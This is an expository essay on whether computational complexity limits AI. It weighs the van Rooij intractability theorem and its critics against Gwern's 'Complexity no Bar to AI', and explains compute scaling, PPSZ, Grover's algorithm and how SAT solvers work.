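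Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, had already proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. His reduction from NP-complete problems uses random choices, so the conclusion that Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast algorithm depends on assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast randomised algorithm (NP ⊄ BPP). This assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because any ordinary algorithm also counts as a randomised one.

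A proof of this kind needs such an assumption. Finding a program of at most K bits that reproduces a list of examples within a given number of steps is a search problem in NP, because one can quickly check a proposed program by running it. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could find such a program whenever one existed.

Two of the paper's claims go further than its proof. According to the paper, attempts to scale up must consume an astronomical amount of time, but NP-hardness, combined with the assumption, rules out only polynomial time. Showing how much time is required would take a stronger hypothesis, such as ETH. The paper also states that the number of examples must be astronomical. But in Hirahara's problem, a number of examples proportional to the size limit is enough to determine the answer, and the difficulty is in computing it.

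### Human behaviour and arbitrary behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, accepts the reduction but argues that it proves a different claim. In the story about Dr. Ingenia, D stands for human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for whatever distribution an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail on those other distributions. The original paper's appendix asks for a method that works regardless of the distribution, and for such a method the proof holds. But that method would have to learn arbitrary functions from examples, and theorists have known since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work that some functions are not learnable.

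This objection seems decisive to me. The reduction from 3-SAT to independent set works because independent set allows any arrangement of points and lines. It does not show whether the problem is hard for one particular arrangement, such as the road map of Sweden. To prove that human behaviour is hard to learn, one would have to translate hard problems into examples of human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues make no such translation, and they write that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition".

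No single distribution could be hard in the required sense. The authors grant that some algorithm generates human behaviour. A "learning method" could ignore the examples and print that algorithm. If K is large enough, this method would solve AI-by-Learning for human behaviour almost instantly. Nobody knows how to write it, but a proof that no efficient method exists would have to rule it out. A proof of intractability must therefore be about a large family of distributions, and someone would also have to show that learning human behaviour requires a method that works for the whole family.

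The standard for success is also so low that a program can meet it by always giving the same answer. Suppose that the situations are questions and the behaviours are short typed replies. A random string of letters is almost never a human reply, but people might say "I don't know" in answer to a fair share of questions. A program that always prints "I don't know" therefore beats random picking by a margin that doesn't shrink as the questions get longer, which is enough to meet the standard. So the theorem's conclusion, read literally, is false of human conversation. By contrast, no stock answer helps in the hard instances of Perfect-vs-Chance, because if one did, simple counting would tell the two cases apart. Raising the standard to something closer to real human-likeness would require a new argument that people's behaviour can't be learned to that standard.

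Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human-level AI with image recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, even though neural networks have been doing it since 2012.

Van Rooij and colleagues apply the theorem to capacities that work across an unlimited range of situations, and they allow that learning may be feasible when situations are very simple. But their proof does not use the range of situations. It puts conditions on the programming language, and none of them distinguishes a person's behaviour from the labelling of photographs at ever higher resolution. The proof therefore gives a defender no basis for dismissing ImageNet as a narrow task.

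### Barriers to a repaired proof

Guerzhoy sees three barriers to repairing the proof by showing that human behaviour itself is hard to learn, though he doesn't claim that such a repair is impossible.

A mathematical proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical definition of it, and nobody has one. The variety of human behaviour doesn't justify treating it as almost arbitrary, because it has regularities that rule out most distributions in advance. For example, the images people see have a layered structure of edges, shapes and objects, and the moves people make in chess obey the rules of the game. One could look for evidence that the remaining distributions are hard to learn, but that would be an empirical study rather than a proof.

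Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as an arbitrary function. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can reconstruct the rule from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people's working memory is small, so they usually carry out such algorithms on paper. Learning may be easy if the examples include what they write down along the way, and the problem becomes artificial if they don't. For instance, no learner can predict a message that someone has encrypted with a one-time pad (a secret random key as long as the message), but no other person could either, so a machine could fail at this and still be as intelligent as people are. Guerzhoy adds that people may mostly carry out known algorithms, whose computer code could be among the training data.

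The remaining barrier to repairing the proof is that every learning method has an inductive bias, meaning it favours some patterns over others. The No Free Lunch theorems imply that no method is better than another across all possible problems, but the differences can be very large on particular kinds of data. A convolutional network, for instance, looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image, which works well for photographs. A repaired proof would have to show that no bias suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy grants that engineers may never find a suitable bias, and says only that nobody has proved they can't.

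Van Rooij and her colleagues qualified the theorem in a talk reported by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch online journal. They stated that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Real learning methods do come with assumptions about what they will find, so the qualified statement is compatible with one of them succeeding. The paper's abstract, however, says that creating systems with human-level cognition is intrinsically intractable.

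Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also questions the assumption that P ≠ NP. A physical process on Earth produced organisms with human language. If P ≠ NP makes producing such organisms intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event occurred. He finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such an event. The proponent in the 2015 debate made the opposite choice, and thought that evolution had been extremely lucky.

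This is a good reply to anyone who says that no efficient process can produce human intelligence, though they should drop that claim rather than conclude that P = NP. It is weaker against the Ingenia theorem, because Dr. Ingenia has to match given examples of behaviour and evolution did not. Children are a closer comparison. They learn to behave much like the people around them, in whatever language and culture they are born into, from a limited number of examples, presumably because their brains have a suitable inductive bias. This shows that such a bias exists, but not that engineers will find one.

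### Why hard training problems have not stopped training

Long before the Ingenia theorem, theorists knew that training a neural network can be NP-hard. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a certain network with only three nodes can fit a given set of training examples. Two nodes receive the inputs, and each adds up the weights of the inputs that are switched on. It outputs 1 if the total stays within a limit and 0 otherwise. The third node outputs 1 when both of the others do. Training means choosing the weights and the limits.

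The proof uses another NP-complete problem, dividing n people into two teams so that no committee falls entirely within one team. Each committee has at least two members. Each training example is a list of people, and the network has one input for each person. The network must output 1 for the empty list, 0 for each list of one person, and 1 for each committee.

If a suitable division exists, the network can fit these examples. The first node gives weight 1 to everyone on the first team and −n to everyone else, with a limit of 1/2, and the second node does the same for the second team. A single person exceeds the limit at their own team's node, so the output is 0. Every committee has a member from each team, so each node's total includes at least one −n, which keeps it within the limit, and the output is 1.

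Conversely, we can get a division from any weights that fit the examples by putting each person on the team of a node that outputs 0 for them alone. If a whole committee ended up on one team, each member's weight would exceed that node's limit. The limit can't be negative, because the node outputs 1 for the empty list, so the committee's total weight would exceed it too, and the network would get that example wrong.

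The problem is hard because the network can have only two nodes. It becomes easy with n nodes, because each person can have their own node, which gives weight 1 to that person, −n to everyone else, and has a limit of 1/2. This network fits all the examples whatever the committees are, and choosing its weights takes no search.

Hirahara's theorem similarly depends on a size limit. In the Perfect cases that his proof constructs, y depends only on whether the number of 1s at certain positions in x is odd or even. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, quickly finds a suitable set of positions. The resulting program is about n bits long, because it has to record whether each of the n positions counts. Deciding whether a much shorter program would work is NP-hard.

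The hard cases therefore all have a size limit below roughly n bits, so the program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation. Dr. Ingenia can avoid these cases by buying a little more memory, which the story allows. Real AI models are usually far longer than the texts or images they receive, so the proof of NP-hardness doesn't apply to learning programs that long.

Learning might be NP-hard even without a tight limit, but according to Hirahara, nobody has proved this for learners that may produce any efficient program. There are reasons to expect a proof to be very difficult. For one, it would settle a major open question by showing that if problems in NP are hard in the worst case, some of them are also hard on average. Hirahara and Nanashima show that if a program could quickly compute, on average, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within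 a time limit, then a single efficient algorithm could learn to continue the output of any efficient random process. That would include human behaviour if brains are efficient computers.

Most theorists doubt that such an algorithm exists, because it could also break ciphers by predicting their output. If some ciphers are secure, then some distributions are unlearnable, even for learners with plenty of memory. This assumption gives van Rooij and colleagues a sounder basis for their theorem about arbitrary distributions, but it doesn't make the theorem more relevant to human behaviour, since the hard examples are now encrypted messages.

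Practical training differs from these problems in more than size. Blum and Rivest ask whether weights exist that fit every example, whereas developers accept weights that make few enough mistakes. Extra data can also help. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes learning problems in which efficient learning is impossible even with many more examples than the minimum, but a small further increase allows much faster algorithms. Photographs and conversations also differ from the examples in these problems because nobody designs them to encode hard puzzles about committees. None of this guarantees that training will work on a new task, so developers have to try it to find out.

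### The authors' later position

In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem as an established result. They write that the sun will die out before machine learning creates human-level AI, and they repeat the claim that existing systems are decoys. They do not mention Guerzhoy's objection, even though it had been public since November 2024. Guerzhoy's 2026 paper lists it as published in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original theorem.

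They concede that AI systems may predict or mimic what people do on well-circumscribed tasks, and say the theorem rules out only human-level performance across all domains. This makes their position easier to reconcile with the success of image recognition. But the proof doesn't justify the exception, because nothing in it distinguishes a circumscribed task from a general one.

Some of the paper's other arguments don't depend on the theorem. For example, tide tables predict high and low water without explaining the tides, and a digital clock and an analogue clock show the same time by different means. A system that predicts human behaviour may likewise explain little about how people think. This is a serious objection to using language models as theories of the mind or as substitutes for participants in psychological experiments. But it would apply equally to a system that imitated people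 perfectly, so it isn't evidence that building such a system is infeasible.

They are also right that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. But forecasters who expect it rarely claim to have a proof. They extrapolate from what training has achieved so far, and a search can succeed without being guaranteed to succeed in every case.

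Van Rooij and colleagues see support for the theorem in experiments where apparently human-like systems failed under stricter testing. But these failures would also be expected if human behaviour were learnable and the systems hadn't learned enough of it yet. The two explanations differ over whether the errors shrink as training improves, which only further testing can settle.

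## The view that complexity theory is no obstacle to general AI

One can accept every theorem about NP-hard problems and still deny that they limit AI in a way that matters. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the fullest case for this view. It mainly argues against the claim that general AI would make little difference because it would struggle with the same exponentially growing problems as people do.

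### The argument against an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, replies that it wouldn't, "because most real-world problems don't scale linearly". He draws an analogy with computational chemistry, where even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size. If designing minds is like that, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next improvement would be 19%, and the series would top out at double the intelligence of the first AI. (In the earlier version that Gwern quotes, the successor was only 70% as intelligent as its designer. Naam had divided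 by the square root of 2 instead of multiplying.)

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, made the point more generally: "Even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity." He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that runaway growth would follow. He granted that complexity is largely about worst cases and that AI gets by with heuristics, but he thought heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some problems "even approximately". Nathan Myhrvold, whom Gwern also quotes, concludes that people who work on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, restates the view that computational hardness is the better guide to what AI can do.

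Gwern reconstructs the reasoning behind such claims. In shortened form, it runs:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or harder.
2. Everyone can solve such tasks only at small sizes, so the best agent manages only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
3. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
4. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run, even if many AIs earn them.

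He thinks that every step is questionable or false.

### What the theorems leave out

Complexity theorems describe how running time grows as inputs get longer without limit, but they don't give the time for any particular size. The hardness results for Go, for example, concern boards of unlimited size, but people play on a 19 by 19 board, where programs have beaten the best players. Myhrvold mentions chess and Go as games that machines have mastered, so his own examples are evidence against his argument. Still, a problem can be impractical to solve at a fixed size even if no theorem proves it. No theorem shows that finding a 256-bit encryption key must take more than a day, yet nobody knows a practical way to find one for a good cipher.

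The theorems also ignore constant factors. Two agents can face the same growth rate but differ a thousandfold in speed because one has better code or specialised chips. If time grows as n^2, the faster agent can solve problems about 32 times as large in the same time. If time grows as 1.01^n, the speed-up adds about 700 to the feasible size, and if it grows as 2^n, it adds about ten. So Gwern is right that the best agent can be far ahead of its rivals, but not on problems where the growth really is 2^n. He also suggests that a quantum computer could make chemistry tractable. It would have to do this by lowering the growth rate, since individual quantum operations are slower than ordinary ones.

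The worst cases may not arise in practice. Gwern cites a planning program that turned a satellite-scheduling problem into a satisfiability formula with almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses. The solver found a plan in 14.5 seconds without backtracking. Such results are good evidence about scheduling problems, but an opponent can deliberately look for bad cases. For example, Quicksort, a standard sorting method, usually needs a few tens of millions of steps to sort a million items, but someone who knows the program and chooses the list can push that towards a trillion.

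An approximate answer is often enough. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that the work can grow exponentially as the required accuracy rises. How fast it grows depends on the problem. For the knapsack problem, ten times the precision takes only about ten times the work. 3-SAT is much harder to approximate. If each clause has three different variables, setting the variables at random satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven-eighths is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once. Walsh is therefore right that some problems are hard to approximate, at least in the worst case.

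Randomised algorithms help less. They work well for testing whether a number is prime. A standard test wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 20 independent runs bring the risk below one in a trillion. But primality testing is in P anyway, and even Schöning's random walk takes exponential time on 3-SAT. Gwern lists ways around hardness in rough order of practical importance and puts randomised algorithms near the bottom.

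Changing the problem ranks much higher on his list. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way by sight, so the owner puts barcodes on the floor. The US National Security Agency often gets around encryption by stealing keys or tampering with equipment, which takes no mathematical breakthrough. This approach works when an agent can alter its surroundings or find another way to get what it wants. If the key is well guarded, the agent still has to solve the original problem.

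### Two planners with unequal computing power

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses a chess example with ten options at every step. Looking four steps ahead then takes 10^4 evaluations. A planner that can make a million evaluations before each move can look six steps ahead, and one that can make a billion can look nine. With about 35 options per step, as in a typical chess position, a thousand times the computing power would add only about two steps.

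Looking three steps further ahead can decide a game. If A is about to walk into a trap that closes on the eighth step, B sees it and A doesn't. Even if such a trap arises on only one in fifty moves on average, a game in which A makes 40 moves has a 55% chance of containing at least one.

In other games the three steps make no difference. Noughts and crosses has at most 362,880 sequences of moves, so both planners can search to the end and every game is a draw. If the consequences of a position appear only after 20 steps, neither planner can search far enough to find them, and the result depends on how well each judges unfinished positions. Where there is no opponent, more computing power may bring a real but small gain. Thompson and colleagues estimate that ten times the computing power improves three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree, so a thousand times would improve them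 by about one degree.

Results from real games suggest that the side with much more computing power usually wins. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a thousandfold increase would give odds of about 65 to 1. The estimate comes from comparing programs between 1957 and 2019, so better software may account for part of the gain.

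In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. A program trained with twice its opponent's computing power won about two games in three, which is odds of 2 to 1. If every further doubling also doubled the odds, a program with ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the computing power, would have odds of about 1,000 to 1. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar growth in playing strength with computing power in Connect Four and Pentago.

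The Hex results also show how both sides of this debate can be right. The computing power needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each increase in board size. If that trend continued, a thousand times the power would extend perfect play only from a 9 by 9 board to a 12 by 12 board, a slight gain consistent with the argument from complexity. Yet a player with a thousand times its opponent's computing power wins almost every game as long as the opponent is well short of perfect, and loses that advantage only when both play perfectly.

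### When a small advantage is enough

Small advantages also accumulate. The chess program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, peaked at 2882. Gwern calculates that, ignoring draws, Komodo would win 94% of games between them and 99.8% of five-game matches. A trained program can also be copied to another computer, whereas each new world-class Go player takes 15 years or more to train.

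His other example is a shipping company with thin profit margins. If it has revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million, cutting costs by 1% raises profit by about a third. But this example conflicts with his point about approximation. If every company can find routes within 0.05% of the optimum with little computation, even a perfect planner would save less than $50,000, under 2% of profit, so greater intelligence would help little.

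The two points are more compatible where people are far from the optimum and approximate answers beat theirs. This is true of Go, where professionals lose about 1.2% of their chance of winning with every move, according to research that Gwern cites. Whether science and business are more like Go or like route planning is an empirical question.

### Whether hardness rules out a rapid rise

Besides the difficulty of design, Naam's calculation assumes that the work a designer can do is proportional to its intelligence, that every generation gets the same time and hardware, and that each designer starts from scratch. With the original team's intelligence set at 1, successive AIs then score 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, approaching 4. If each designer can instead build on earlier work, the same square law gives 2, 3.5, 5.1 and 6.8, and intelligence keeps growing indefinitely, though steadily rather than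 explosively.

Gwern objects mainly to the assumption that resources are fixed, since an AI could acquire more computers. He also argues that AI only has to end up well above the human level, not grow more intelligent forever, and even Naam's ceiling is an AI four times as intelligent as the whole team that built the first one. Naam agrees that human-level digital minds would be "a big deal". Gwern adds that people have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and have remade the planet, even though each additional neuron probably brings diminishing returns. He tells a fable in which a worm with 302 neurons reasons that mazes are exponentially hard, so a creature with thousands of neurons would do hardly better.

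On diminishing returns, Walsh notes that if each improvement is half the size of the last, an AI can never more than double its intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that some shrinking improvements still add up to infinity, such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Yampolskiy is right about this sum, but it takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. It therefore does not model an intelligence explosion, and neither series is evidence about AI.

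A January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, uses evidence from chess ratings, which rose linearly for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. If designing machines is similar, the post argues, intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses the results of Thompson and colleagues in a similar way.

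But whether the growth looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Elo is a logarithmic scale, and 242 extra points multiply the odds of winning by about four. Measured in odds, chess programs also improved exponentially. Walsh himself notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Complexity theory can't determine which scale is right for the ability to design machines, or how hard such design is. The Princeton post admits that nobody knows, though its author finds diminishing returns very plausible. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, a rebuttal of Naam, compares the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations by multiplying probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

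So the argument from complexity doesn't rule out a rapid rise, but Gwern's replies don't show that one will happen, since diminishing returns could still slow progress.

### The dispute over protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Naam listed protein folding among the problems that remained hard despite decades of faster computers. Theorists had also proved that a simplified version is NP-hard. In that version, the chain is a string of beads on a grid, and the task is to fold it so that as many water-avoiding beads as possible end up next to each other.

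Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, said in 2008 that he expected superintelligent machines to solve protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is far from superintelligent, later predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins. The user who shared Gwern's essay on LessWrong took this as proof that the pessimism based on NP-hardness had been wrong.

The theorem is about every possible chain, whereas AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins found in living things. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* argues that evolution had already selected a tractable class of chains, and that AlphaFold relies on a lot of information about that class. For example, it compares a protein with its relatives in other species, which a random chain doesn't have. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they are probably close to each other in the folded shape.

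The speed of natural folding doesn't rule out NP-hardness, although some people in these discussions argued that it does. One chain folding in a second doesn't show how the time grows with length, and a chain may settle into a stable shape that isn't the best possible one.

AlphaFold therefore contradicts no theorem, but it counts against Naam's use of the example, because many of the cases people care about turned out to be manageable. The critique's point matters more for designing proteins unlike any in nature, because the regularities AlphaFold learned may not hold for them. Even then, a designer needs only one chain that does the job and can discard those whose shapes are hard to predict.

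### How much evidence a complexity class provides

In the LessWrong thread *Complexity No Bar to AI*, the user who shared the essay first claimed that a problem's complexity class is almost no evidence about what an AI could do with it. A commenter replied that fast sorting algorithms are strong evidence that sorting is easy, and that the apparent lack of a polynomial-time method for simulating quantum mechanics is strong evidence that simulating it is hard. The commenter thought complexity was a decent guide despite many exceptions, especially when it concerns approximate answers in average cases. The original poster then withdrew the strong claim, removed parts of the post and defended a weaker claim. *10 quick takes about AGI* takes the strong position that complexity theory "does not say anything practical about the bounds on AI".

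The weaker claim is easier to defend. Cooper's theorem is a good reason not to build a general AI around exact inference in arbitrary Bayesian networks, but it is not a good reason to expect every other design to fail.

Gwern concedes that complexity theory shows "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent". If the usual conjectures are true, no intelligence will find perfect moves on arbitrarily large Go boards or quickly solve every 3-SAT formula. Undecidable problems will stay undecidable even if those conjectures are false. Yampolskiy accepts this last point but says a superintelligence wouldn't need to solve undecidable problems. He also suggests that quantum computers would avoid most of the limits from complexity. That is too hopeful, because theorists don't expect quantum computers to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

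Gwern also says that a better argument for limits would have to show how much a given amount of computing power and data improves an AI's performance on a realistic range of tasks, allow for the extra resources the AI could acquire, and then trace the economic, military or social results.

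## How far more computing power goes

Gwern's question of how much a given amount of computing power improves performance has an exact answer for worst-case inputs to a known algorithm. Suppose the algorithm takes c^n steps on a formula with n variables, and the computer can carry out B steps in the time available. The largest formula it is sure to handle has c^n = B, so n = log B / log c. With F times as much computing power, the limit becomes

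n = log(F × B) / log c = log B / log c + log F / log c.

Suppose an algorithm takes c^n steps to solve a problem with n variables, and computing power grows by a factor of F. The largest problem it can solve in a given time then grows by log F / log c variables, whether the limit was 50 variables before or 5,000. If the algorithm takes n^3 steps, the same increase in power multiplies the limit by the cube root of F.

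For 3-SAT, c is 2 if the program tries every setting. The best proven bound that matters at practical sizes gives a c of about 1.307. The subexponential algorithms of October 2026, if correct, would beat any fixed c on large enough formulas. The table shows what various gains in computing power add.

| Gain in computing power | 2^n steps | 1.307^n steps | n^3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 times | 0.6 more variables | 1.5 more variables | inputs 1.1 times as large |
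| 5 times | 2.3 more | 6 more | 1.7 times |
| 10,000 times | 13 more | 34 more | 22 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 more | 52 more | 100 times |

The fivefold gain is one year's growth in the computing power that developers use to train frontier language models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November. That computing power has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and a millionfold gain would take between eight and nine years at the same pace. Most of the growth comes from spending more. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while the performance of AI chips per dollar improves by only 49%, so someone with a fixed budget can add less than one variable a year to the problems they can solve by exhaustive search. The pace may also slow, because training runs have been getting longer and Epoch AI expects them to reach their economic limit of about nine months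 around 2027.

Epoch AI estimates that training the model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If each operation could test one setting, that many operations could cover every setting of a formula with only 88 variables.

### Where the figure 1.307 comes from

The algorithm behind this figure is PPSZ, named after Ramamohan Paturi, Pavel Pudlák, Michael Saks and Francis Zane. It goes through the variables in random order. If a small group of clauses already forces the next variable's value, the algorithm uses that value. Otherwise it picks one at random. If the final assignment doesn't satisfy the formula, it starts again with a new random order.

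Each variable that the clauses force saves a coin flip, which halves the expected number of attempts. When a formula has exactly one solution, the clauses force each variable with a probability of at least about 61%, if the groups are allowed to be large enough. With 100 variables, about 39 coin flips must come out right, which takes roughly 400 billion attempts.

The proven base for formulas with any number of solutions fell from 1.3633 in 1998 to 1.307 in 2011, with Timon Hertli's *3-SAT Faster and Simpler*. This allows about 16% more variables in the same number of steps. Progress since then has been tiny. *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* (Jiang and Cai, 2026) lowered the proven base for the original PPSZ algorithm from 1.307031594 to 1.307031578, which halves the proven limit on running time only for formulas with more than 50 million variables. The paper improves the proof and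 leaves the algorithm unchanged, so PPSZ may be faster than anyone has shown.

A larger reduction in c would help more than a faster computer, because lowering c multiplies the feasible problem size, while a faster computer adds to it.

### What a quantum computer would add

Lov Grover's quantum algorithm finds one marked item among N in about 0.785 × √N lookups, whereas an ordinary computer needs N/2 on average. A quantum computer's state assigns each item a number called an amplitude, whose square is the probability of reading out that item. All the amplitudes start equal. Each round flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude, then replaces every amplitude x with 2m − x, where m is the average amplitude.

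With four items, each amplitude starts at 1/2. The sign flip turns the marked one into −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. The next step turns the three others into 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 and the marked one into 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so one lookup finds the item with certainty. With more items, each round shifts only a little amplitude, which is why the number of rounds grows with √N.

Before Grover's discovery, Charles Bennett and colleagues had already proved that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better, as *An information-theoretic analysis of Grover's algorithm* recounts. The proof in *Early days following Grover's quantum search algorithm* (2017) compares two runs of the same algorithm, one in which the checker accepts only item r and one in which it rejects everything. The algorithm can find r only if the two runs end in clearly different states.

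Each lookup makes the runs diverge only in proportion to the amplitude on r. In the run that rejects everything, the squared amplitudes of all N items add up to 1 at each lookup, so over k lookups some item's squared amplitudes add up to at most k/N. That item's amplitudes then add up to at most k/√N. If r is that item, the final states differ by at most about 2k/√N, so k has to grow in proportion to √N for the runs to be told apart. Zalka's *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* shows that Grover's algorithm gives the highest possible chance of success for any number of lookups up to 0.785 × √N.

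On a quantum computer, Grover's method can search all settings of a 3-SAT formula with n variables in time proportional to 2^(n/2), or about 1.414^n. On large formulas this is slower than PPSZ on an ordinary computer, which takes about 1.307^n. Applying Grover's method to PPSZ's random choices is faster than either, because it lowers the base from 1.307 to its square root, about 1.143. At equal speed per step, this doubles the number of variables that can be handled in the same time, but the time still grows exponentially.

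Adding quantum computers speeds up an unstructured search less than adding ordinary computers does. Zalka also proved that no way of sharing the search among quantum computers is better than giving each machine its own part of the items. A million quantum computers therefore finish only a thousand times faster than one, while a million ordinary computers finish a million times faster than one.

These proofs apply to algorithms that learn about the problem only by testing items. They don't rule out a faster quantum algorithm that uses the clauses themselves, although nobody has found one that makes 3-SAT easy.

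Ordinary programs that make use of the clauses are already hard for quantum computers to beat. Brehm and Weggemans (2024), in *Assessing fault-tolerant quantum advantage for k-SAT with structure*, compared estimated quantum running times with those of the program that won a 2023 satisfiability competition. They used random formulas to which they could add structure like that of industrial formulas. Almost all the quantum speed-ups vanished once the formulas had even minimal structure. With a one-day limit, only Grover's algorithm could beat the winning program, and only in a narrow range of cases if the measure of resources ignored how many of the demanding quantum operations ran in parallel.

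### How solvers handle millions of variables

Programs for satisfiability, known as SAT solvers, easily handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables, according to *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021). If solving took 1.307^n steps, a formula with ten million variables would need a number of steps more than a million digits long. The solvers succeed because these formulas are far from the worst case.

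Most of them use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), in which the solver turns every dead end into a new clause. The unsatisfiable formula from the beginning, with four variables and nine clauses, is large enough to show how this works:

1. a or b or c
2. (not a) or b or d
3. (not b) or c or d
4. a or (not c) or (not d)
5. (not a) or (not b) or (not d)
6. a or (not c) or d
7. (not a) or b or (not d)
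8. a or (not b) or (not d)
9. (not a) or (not b) or d

The solver first guesses that a is true, which forces nothing yet, and then that b is true. Clause 5 now forces d to be false, and with d false, clause 9 fails. Setting a forced value, as the solver did with d, is called propagation, and Ganesh (2011) notes that solvers spend most of their time on it.

The solver then finds which guesses caused the conflict. Clauses 5 and 9 differ only in d, so together they imply "(not a) or (not b)". The solver adds this as clause 10 and goes back to the point just after the guess about a, where clause 10 forces b to be false. Clause 2 then forces d to be true, and clause 7 fails. Clauses 2, 7 and 10 together imply "not a", so the solver goes back to the start and permanently sets a to false.

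The solver next guesses that b is true. Clause 8 forces d to be false, clause 3 forces c to be true, and clause 6 fails. The solver learns "a or (not b)" from these three clauses, which forces b to be false because a is false. Clause 1 now forces c to be true, clause 4 forces d to be false, and clause 6 fails again. There are no guesses left to undo, so the formula has no solution. The solver has proved this with three guesses instead of checking all 16 settings, and another program can check the proof by going through the learned clauses.

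Learning saves much more work on larger formulas. Suppose the solver had guessed 20 unrelated variables between a and b. Simple backtracking could run into the same conflict once for each of their roughly one million settings. Clause 10 contains none of these variables, so a CDCL solver jumps back past all 20 guesses and never runs into that conflict again.

*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) describes several refinements that make this fast. Solvers give priority to guessing variables involved in recent conflicts, which keeps the search in one part of the formula. They regularly delete learned clauses that seem useless, because these would otherwise fill the memory. They also restart often, dropping all guesses but keeping the learned clauses, to escape an unlucky early guess.

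To speed up propagation, a solver tracks only two terms in each clause. A clause can't force a variable's value while two of its terms could still be true, so the solver can skip it until one of the tracked terms becomes false. Setting a variable therefore requires checking only a small share of the clauses.

### Why structure helps, and which formulas lack it

*Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) found that the variables of industrial formulas, unlike those of random formulas, fall into clear groups, with most clauses linking variables in the same group.

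If 2,000 variables fall into 100 separate groups of 20, a program can search each group on its own, which takes about 100 million steps in total instead of 2^2,000. If ten further variables link the groups, the program can repeat the search for each of the 1,024 settings of those ten variables, which takes about 100 billion steps.

But groups can't be the whole explanation. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, proved that satisfiability remains NP-hard even for formulas whose groups are clear by a wide class of measures. For example, adding many separate, easy groups to a hard formula gives the larger formula a clear structure but leaves the hard part as hard as before.

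The 2021 work on hierarchical structure measures groups within groups. These measures correlate strongly with solvers' running times and very accurately separate easy industrial formulas from hard random or artificial ones. However, no measure proposed so far both predicts running times well and has a proof that solvers are fast when it is favourable. For now, the only reliable way to tell whether a new industrial formula is easy is to run a solver on it.

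Solvers still fail on some quite small formulas. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran the solver Glucose on 241 formulas from the early 1990s. It solved almost all in under a second but failed to solve five within 15 minutes. These five have only about 3,000 variables each and encode parity puzzles like those in Hirahara's proof. Some newer solvers add Gaussian elimination to deal with parity.

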